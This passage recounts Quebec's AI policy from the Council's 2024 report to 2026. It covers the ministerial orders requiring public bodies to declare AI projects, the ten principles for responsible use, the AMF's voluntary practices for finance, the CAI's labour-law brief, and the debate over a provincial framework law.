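Only two of the 12 priority recommendations concern the proposed framework law and its regulator. Another, RP-3, is to review labour law and social policy to protect workers from technological unemployment, management by algorithm and the loss of key skills. Some questionnaire respondents wanted employees to have the right to refuse to use an AI system, or to train one that might replace them. RP-3 does not include this right, but the report proposes a permanent forum for unions and employers to discuss AI.

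Two recommendations deal with training, and six would expand AI research, the AI industry, the supply of data and computing power, or the government's use of AI. The Council argued for these partly on economic grounds, citing a study by the consulting firm PwC which estimated that strong adoption of AI could raise the productivity of Quebec's organisations by 12% and its gross domestic product by 15% by 2035. A newspaper could reasonably have presented the report as a plan for regulation or for growth.

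RP-6 proposes significant investment in research, especially in the social sciences and humanities, with AI safety among the subjects. RP-8 would increase the computing power available in Quebec and support an international "CERN of AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, with a branch in the province. The laboratory could build ambitious systems for health or education without commercial pressure. Regulators and researchers could also use the added computing power to test large companies' systems for flaws. RP-12, the last on the list, would create a transitional steering committee within three months to draw up an action plan and a timetable.

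The report takes severe risks seriously but does not organise its proposals around them. Its summary opens with the March 2023 call for a pause, and its introduction adds an October appeal, also signed by Bengio, for strong measures against the risks of AI development. The report mentions that software for discovering medicines could help someone design toxins or pathogens. A box in the research chapter discusses alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want. Its title refers to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it. The report leaves the control of very capable systems mostly to further study, and its proposed law concentrates on surveillance, discrimination and undisclosed chatbots.

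### Reactions from February to April 2024

Many of the organisations that responded had helped to produce the report. IVADO, whose representative had co-led the investment theme, called the report a "visionary move" on 6 February. Its *"Prêt pour l'IA" report* (2024) emphasised IVADO's collaboration and the fit between the recommendations and its research programme. It put leadership and research first and presented regulation as part of being a responsible leader. The order of engineers also highlighted its president's role in the governance theme. These endorsements show that important institutions were willing to support the report in public, but they are poor evidence of how people outside the process saw it.

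The law firm BLG told clients in the headline of *Ready for AI* (2024) that the Council was calling for AI legislation. In March, the research observatory Obvia (2024) published a digest of the report. Obvia, whose director Lyse Langlois had co-led the theme on society, noted that Quebec's AI sector consists mainly of small and medium-sized businesses. It stressed that provincial rules had to take account of norms adopted elsewhere if those businesses were to remain competitive.

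Unions took part in the process from the start, in different ways. Gingras's federation helped lead the theme on work. The Confédération des syndicats nationaux (CSN), another large union federation, answered the questionnaire, as did its affiliated teachers' federation. The analysis does not attach names to arguments, so none of them can be attributed to the CSN. Jobs accounted for only 7% of the answers about AI's main risks, but 20% of the 365 additional contributions on particular themes dealt with employment.

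On 27 September 2023, five weeks before the forum, the jurists Céline Castets-Renard and Hulin argued for legislation in the French pages of the magazine *Policy Options*, under a headline saying that the time for an AI law had come. Hulin was then co-leading the Council's governance theme, so at least one of the people guiding that discussion had publicly supported legislation before the Council finished its work.

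The constitutional scholar Benoît Pelletier wrote in the same magazine that day about whether Ottawa or the provinces had jurisdiction over AI. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy relied on his article to argue that Quebec can and should make full use of its powers over property, civil rights and local matters. On 4 April 2024, *Policy Options* published an article by Lahcen Fatah with a headline about Quebec's potential to become a leader in responsible AI. The headline emphasized leadership over legislation, much as IVADO had.

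### The case against a separate Quebec law

Sceptical views were more apparent in the questionnaire answers than among the organisations that welcomed the report. A minority of respondents thought the state should not intervene in AI because regulation would do harm. At the other extreme, a few wanted a general moratorium, with the government authorising development step by step. IBM Canada and several Quebec AI companies responded, but it is impossible to tell which arguments were theirs.

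Their best objection concerns Quebec's size. A company that sells software worldwide can adapt to a European Union law, but may decide that a province of about nine million people is not worth the trouble. Local start-ups cannot avoid the province so easily and would bear the cost, while the law would not reach some developers abroad. In 2024 those start-ups also faced the prospect of a federal AI law. Some respondents doubted that any government could classify the risks of such a fast-changing technology, and preferred general rules that protect people whatever tool causes the damage. Quebec already had such rules in its Civil Code, its charter of rights and Law 25.

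The Council accepted part of this. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy acknowledge that many small businesses were already struggling to comply with the new privacy rules because they lacked skills and money, and recommend that any new burden come with support. They also want Quebec's law to fit with federal and international standards so that it does not become a trade barrier. In their view, harmonised rules need not be identical, and Quebec could go further than others where it had jurisdiction.

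The report also argues that regulation and innovation do not necessarily conflict, since clear rules help companies plan. It cites the business scholar Michael Porter's example of Dutch restrictions on farm chemicals, which pushed flower growers to develop closed systems that needed less pesticide. The example is weak evidence for AI regulation because the Dutch rules addressed a known pollutant, whereas an AI regulator would often be dealing with harms that nobody had yet measured. It was also uncertain whether buyers would pay more for software certified in Quebec.

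The Council's most convincing reply was that the federal bill covered neither public bodies nor individuals, so it would not apply to an algorithm used by a Quebec school or hospital. This is a strong argument for provincial rules on the public sector, but a weaker one for a separate law covering companies. The government also did not need a framework law to regulate public bodies. The report also proposed a public register of AI systems used in the administration, and the government responded by announcing that public bodies would have to declare their AI projects.

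## The government's response and the debate through 2025

The Council had delivered its report to Fitzgibbon's economy ministry, but Éric Caire issued the first rules in response to it. On 29 February 2024, 24 days after the report became public, Caire announced that public bodies would have to declare their AI projects to his ministry, the MCN. In the Gouvernement du Québec release, he said he was responding to the report "with concrete actions", and Luc Sirois praised his leadership.

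Caire's job allowed him to regulate the administration's own technology by ministerial order, which is binding and needs no new vote in the National Assembly, but regulating companies would have required a bill. Fitzgibbon had said in April 2023 that there would ultimately be legislation, but the government tabled no framework bill in 2024 or 2025.

### Declaring projects to the ministry

The order of 28 February 2024 requires every public body to report its AI systems, projects and other initiatives to the MCN's deputy minister by 15 June each year, with a description of each. The SFPQ's *Considérations sur l'arrêté 2024-01 du ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024) sets out these requirements. The SFPQ, a public servants' union with about 43,000 members, sent this opinion to the ministry in April without being asked. The opinion's account of the order mentions neither an audit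 of the declarations nor a penalty for omissions.

According to the February release, public bodies would also have to follow any AI recommendation or framework the ministry might issue. This could matter more than the declarations, because it would let the ministry make later guidance binding.

The release presented the declaration duty as the answer to the Council's call for a public register of AI systems in the administration. The duty is broader than the register in one respect, since it covers projects as well as systems already in use, so the ministry can learn about a tool before it affects anyone. But a declaration goes to an official, whereas a parent or a journalist could consult a register. For example, a school service centre that uses software to predict which pupils will drop out has to tell the MCN, but the order does not require it to tell the pupils' families.

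The MCN was also promoting the projects it was now supposed to track. On the same day, Caire presented a centre of expertise in AI, analytics and automation, whose teams were to speed up digital projects across the administration. Its goals included better services and lower costs. The Council had wanted an authority independent of the government to oversee AI.

### What the union wanted published

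The SFPQ welcomed the central collection of information but wanted the ministry to publish all of it as a register. The union considered the government's existing online table of technology projects a poor substitute. By taking part in the Council's consultation, it had learned of AI projects missing from the table. It also complained that the table described projects in generic jargon and mainly tracked cost overruns and delays, with little about what the projects would do for citizens.

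The union asked that the declarations also include an analysis of each system's risks and expected effects, details of all subcontracting, and the source code. It wanted a second update every December and the same duties for state enterprises, including the electricity company Hydro-Québec. It also asked the ministry to guarantee that digital services would be optional and would supplement other ways of dealing with the government.

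The SFPQ had its own reasons for wanting the information, since it represents employees whose work AI may change and could use details of subcontracting to argue against outsourcing. But people who depend on public services would want much of the same information, especially the risk analysis.

The request for source code is harder to defend. The union wanted everything in the declarations made public, so including the code would mean publishing it. Suppliers would object that this exposed their trade secrets, and some public bodies would have legitimate security concerns. Neither is a strong reason to withhold each system's name, purpose and supplier, and publishing those would already give the public much of what the Council had proposed.

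### Ten principles and a power to verify

Caire's second order, dated 27 June 2024, contains ten principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies. They are respect for people and the rule of law; inclusion and equity; reliability and robustness; security; efficiency and relevance; sustainability; transparency; explainability; responsibility; and competence. The Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2024-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024) gives the full text.

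The principles apply from the planning of a system to its withdrawal. A public body that buys a system from a company must make sure that the company respects them too. The effort required depends on the risks and expected benefits, so a tool that summarises meeting notes needs less scrutiny than one that helps diagnose patients.

Each principle comes with an example of how a public body could show compliance. For security, it could obtain a written opinion from its information security staff. For competence, it could train employees before adding generative AI to their office software. The example for efficiency and relevance sets a low bar because a business case can show either that AI is essential to solving a problem or simply that it would improve a process.

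As written, the principle of explainability is broader than Law 25. It calls for a clear explanation of "decisions, predictions or actions" that concern a person, while Law 25 requires an explanation only on request and only for an exclusively automated decision. A dropout score is a prediction, so the principle covers it even if a counsellor decides which pupils to help. But the order gives the pupil's parents no way to demand the explanation, sets no deadline for providing it and names no one to whom they can complain.

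Enforcement is up to the government. Caire adopted the principles under his power to set directions for managing information technology, and under the order, compliance "may" be subject to verification under the same Act. The order contains no penalty and does not require anyone to publish the results. Someone harmed by a public body's use of AI would have to rely on Law 25, the charters of rights or the general law.

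In September 2024, someone used the access-to-information law to request all documentation on producing a regulatory framework for AI in the administration. The ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (2024) replied on 10 October by pointing to three published documents, none of which regulates private companies: the two orders and the 2021–2026 strategy for using AI in the administration.

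### The plan for 2024–2026

*Mesures clés 2024-2026* (2025), from the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, updated that strategy and announced more duties for public bodies. They would have to clearly identify any service to citizens that used AI, and label images, video and audio they made with generative AI. The ministry wanted people to know when they were dealing with an AI system or when a decision was based on algorithms. Unlike Law 25, the plan would cover decisions in which a human also played a part. It is vaguer about AI that only employees see, for which the ministry promised "attention".

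The ministry also intended to propose a directive on responsibility for AI and its use in automated decisions, and a tool for assessing a system's risks and effects. Federal institutions had been subject to a similar directive since 2019. Other measures were meant to make AI easier to adopt, including training, a place to test new systems, and more AI products in a government catalogue from which public bodies can buy without a call for tenders.

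The plan uses the first declarations, collected in 2024, as evidence of AI's benefits. Examples include managing hospital patient flow, identifying pupils in difficulty, and translating or redacting documents. The plan does not list the systems or the public bodies using them. The ministry also postponed its own consultation of citizens about AI in public services, saying it would complement the Council's work.

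| Measure | Who is bound | Who checks | Consequence of a breach | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 28 February 2024 | Public bodies | The MCN receives declarations | The SFPQ's account mentions none | No register of the declarations |
| Order of 27 June 2024 | Public bodies, including for systems they buy | The government may verify compliance | No penalty in the order | The principles, but no required compliance report |
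| Disclosure duty planned for 2024–2026 | Public bodies | Not specified in the plan | Not specified in the plan | Labels on services and media that use AI |

Caire presented the declarations as a response to the register recommendation. Two years later, the CAI was still asking for a central register in its five-year report.

The Council had urged the government to begin work on a framework law without delay, but the ministry said in its plan that it would continue analysing existing law, take account of AI laws adopted elsewhere, and work on legislative proposals "if required". By the spring of 2025, both ministers from the 2023 consultation had left cabinet. Fitzgibbon left politics in September 2024, and Caire resigned as minister in February 2025.

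The government was willing to legislate on digital technology when the subject was French-language culture. A law that received assent on 12 December 2025 aims to make French-language cultural content easier to find on digital platforms. Like a framework law, it leaves important details to regulations. Six months later, the second report of the government's advisory committee on the subject, *La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l'ère de l'IA* (Beaudoin, Duhaime and colleagues, 2026), was still calling for those regulations.

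### Voluntary practices for finance

The AMF, Quebec's financial regulator, had acted before Caire. On 12 February 2024, a week after the Council's report, it published a discussion paper with 30 best practices for using AI in finance. They covered consumer protection, transparency, the suitability of AI systems, and the management of their design, use and risks. The Autorité des marchés financiers' *Rendez-vous 2024* (2024) release stated that none of them was a new obligation. The AMF asked the industry for comments by 14 June and planned round tables, which might later help it improve existing rules or write new ones.

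The Council had cited the AMF as a model of a specialised regulator with wide powers. The paper shows the advantage of using such a body, since the AMF could consult the companies it already supervised without waiting for a new statute. It also shows the limits of voluntary guidance. A credit union that followed the transparency practices might tell a loan applicant that software had made a recommendation to her loan officer, but it would break no new rule by saying nothing.

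### Should labour law cover AI?

The Council's report had also recommended a review of labour law. The labour ministry then held a consultation on digital change in the workplace and asked whether labour statutes should include specific measures on AI. In *L'IA au travail*, a brief dated 27 January 2025, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) replied that the government should add such measures to labour statutes or to another law.

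The brief contains the CAI's most detailed criticism of Law 25 from this period. Besides the late notice and the limit to fully automated decisions, the CAI objected that the law does not specify how significant an action must be to count as a decision. The rights are also individual, so they are of little use to a group of employees who object to a whole system.

The CAI also pointed to a broader weakness in privacy law. Employers may collect only the information they need, but they are the first to judge what they need. When the CAI examined time clocks that scan employees' fingerprints or faces, it found that employers rarely had a serious reason for using them beyond convenience. Asking for consent may not help, because employees may feel unable to refuse.

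The Commission d'accès à l'information made six recommendations. Employers would have to describe their AI and surveillance systems in their privacy policies, including the main factors behind the results and any audits. They would have to disclose plans for fully or partly automated decisions as soon as the plans were confirmed, and work with employees to analyse how such systems affect fundamental rights. Employees could collectively obtain some of the data a system used or generated, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.

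If a manager reads every job application alongside a score from a computer program and makes a genuine decision, section 12.1 of the private-sector privacy Act does not require the employer to mention the score. The CAI's proposal would require the employer to disclose that it planned to use such a system. The CAI included job candidates in its recommendations because they face similar risks.

The CAI's sixth recommendation was to ban certain uses, naming the recognition of emotions or psychological states, most biometric categorisation, and fully automated decisions with major effects on employees, such as dismissals. It argued that emotion recognition software can produce false conclusions and lead to unfair treatment, because the way people show feelings varies with the individual, the situation and the culture. The ban on automated dismissals would go well beyond Law 25, which allows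 an employer to automate the decision if it informs the employee and offers them a chance to be heard.

The main practical objection is how much information employers would have to disclose. A small shop that buys scheduling software may not know which factors the software uses, and the Council had already found that many small businesses were struggling with Law 25. The CAI could reply that an employer who cannot explain how a program evaluates people should not rely on it. This argument is persuasive for hiring and dismissal, but less so for a program that only suggests who should work on Saturday. The duties would be easier to justify if they varied with the program's effect on the employee.

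The CAI cited a Radio-Canada article by Philippe de Montigny, published on 12 October 2024, whose headline said that Uber was changing drivers' pay with a "secret" algorithm. It used this article and reports from Europe to argue that opaque systems were controlling more of the conditions of platform work.

### The end of the federal bill

The federal AI bill, C-27, died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. It would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of high-impact AI systems, and created a federal AI and data commissioner. In the April 2023 letter in *La Presse*, Bengio and others had urged Parliament to pass it.

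The end of the federal bill left a larger gap in regulation, and companies could no longer object that a Quebec law would duplicate one that was about to pass in Ottawa. But Quebec also lost the Canadian standard with which the Council had hoped to harmonise its rules. Acting alone, it would have had more trouble persuading companies to adapt their products to its requirements.

On 19 May 2025, *La Presse* asked in a column's headline whether Montreal was still an AI hub. A month later, Desroches and Yelle (2025), of the law firm Lavery, took up the question in *IA : Nous sommes à la croisée des chemins*. They wondered whether Quebec's research spending was producing successful companies and whether too much regulation could hold those companies back. They noted that federal privacy law remained unchanged and that the intentions of Mark Carney's new government were uncertain. They also wrote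 that protecting the public was as important as helping businesses compete, and warned that technologies that conflict with a society's values are hard to remove once established.

Radio-Canada's *Le bilan de l'innovateur en chef du Québec*, published on 5 December 2024, had also looked at Sirois's record as chief innovator and his efforts to get companies to use AI.

On 26 November 2025, a witness told the House of Commons ethics committee in Ottawa that it is often wiser to legislate slowly, according to the ETHI (2025) transcript. The witness pointed out that Quebec took five years to follow the European Union's 2016 privacy regulation with Law 25, and that the EU had already begun to retreat from parts of its AI law, which came into force in August 2024.

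The EU's retreat is a good reason not to copy its AI law unchanged. Law 25 is a weaker argument for waiting. Quebec took the time to learn from Europe, but it still passed the law in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The federal privacy reform was part of Bill C-27 and died with it.

### The position in 2026

A senior MCN official told La Presse Canadienne that 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 AI projects as of June 2026. L'Écho de Laval ran the agency's story under the headline *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA*. Also in June, Beaudoin and colleagues recommended a Quebec strategy on culture and AI. After the October election, the new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, appointed Anne Nguyen minister delegate for AI and digital technology. Regional radio station CIME's report on the appointment, *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026), mentioned her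 expertise in AI but no plan for a framework law.
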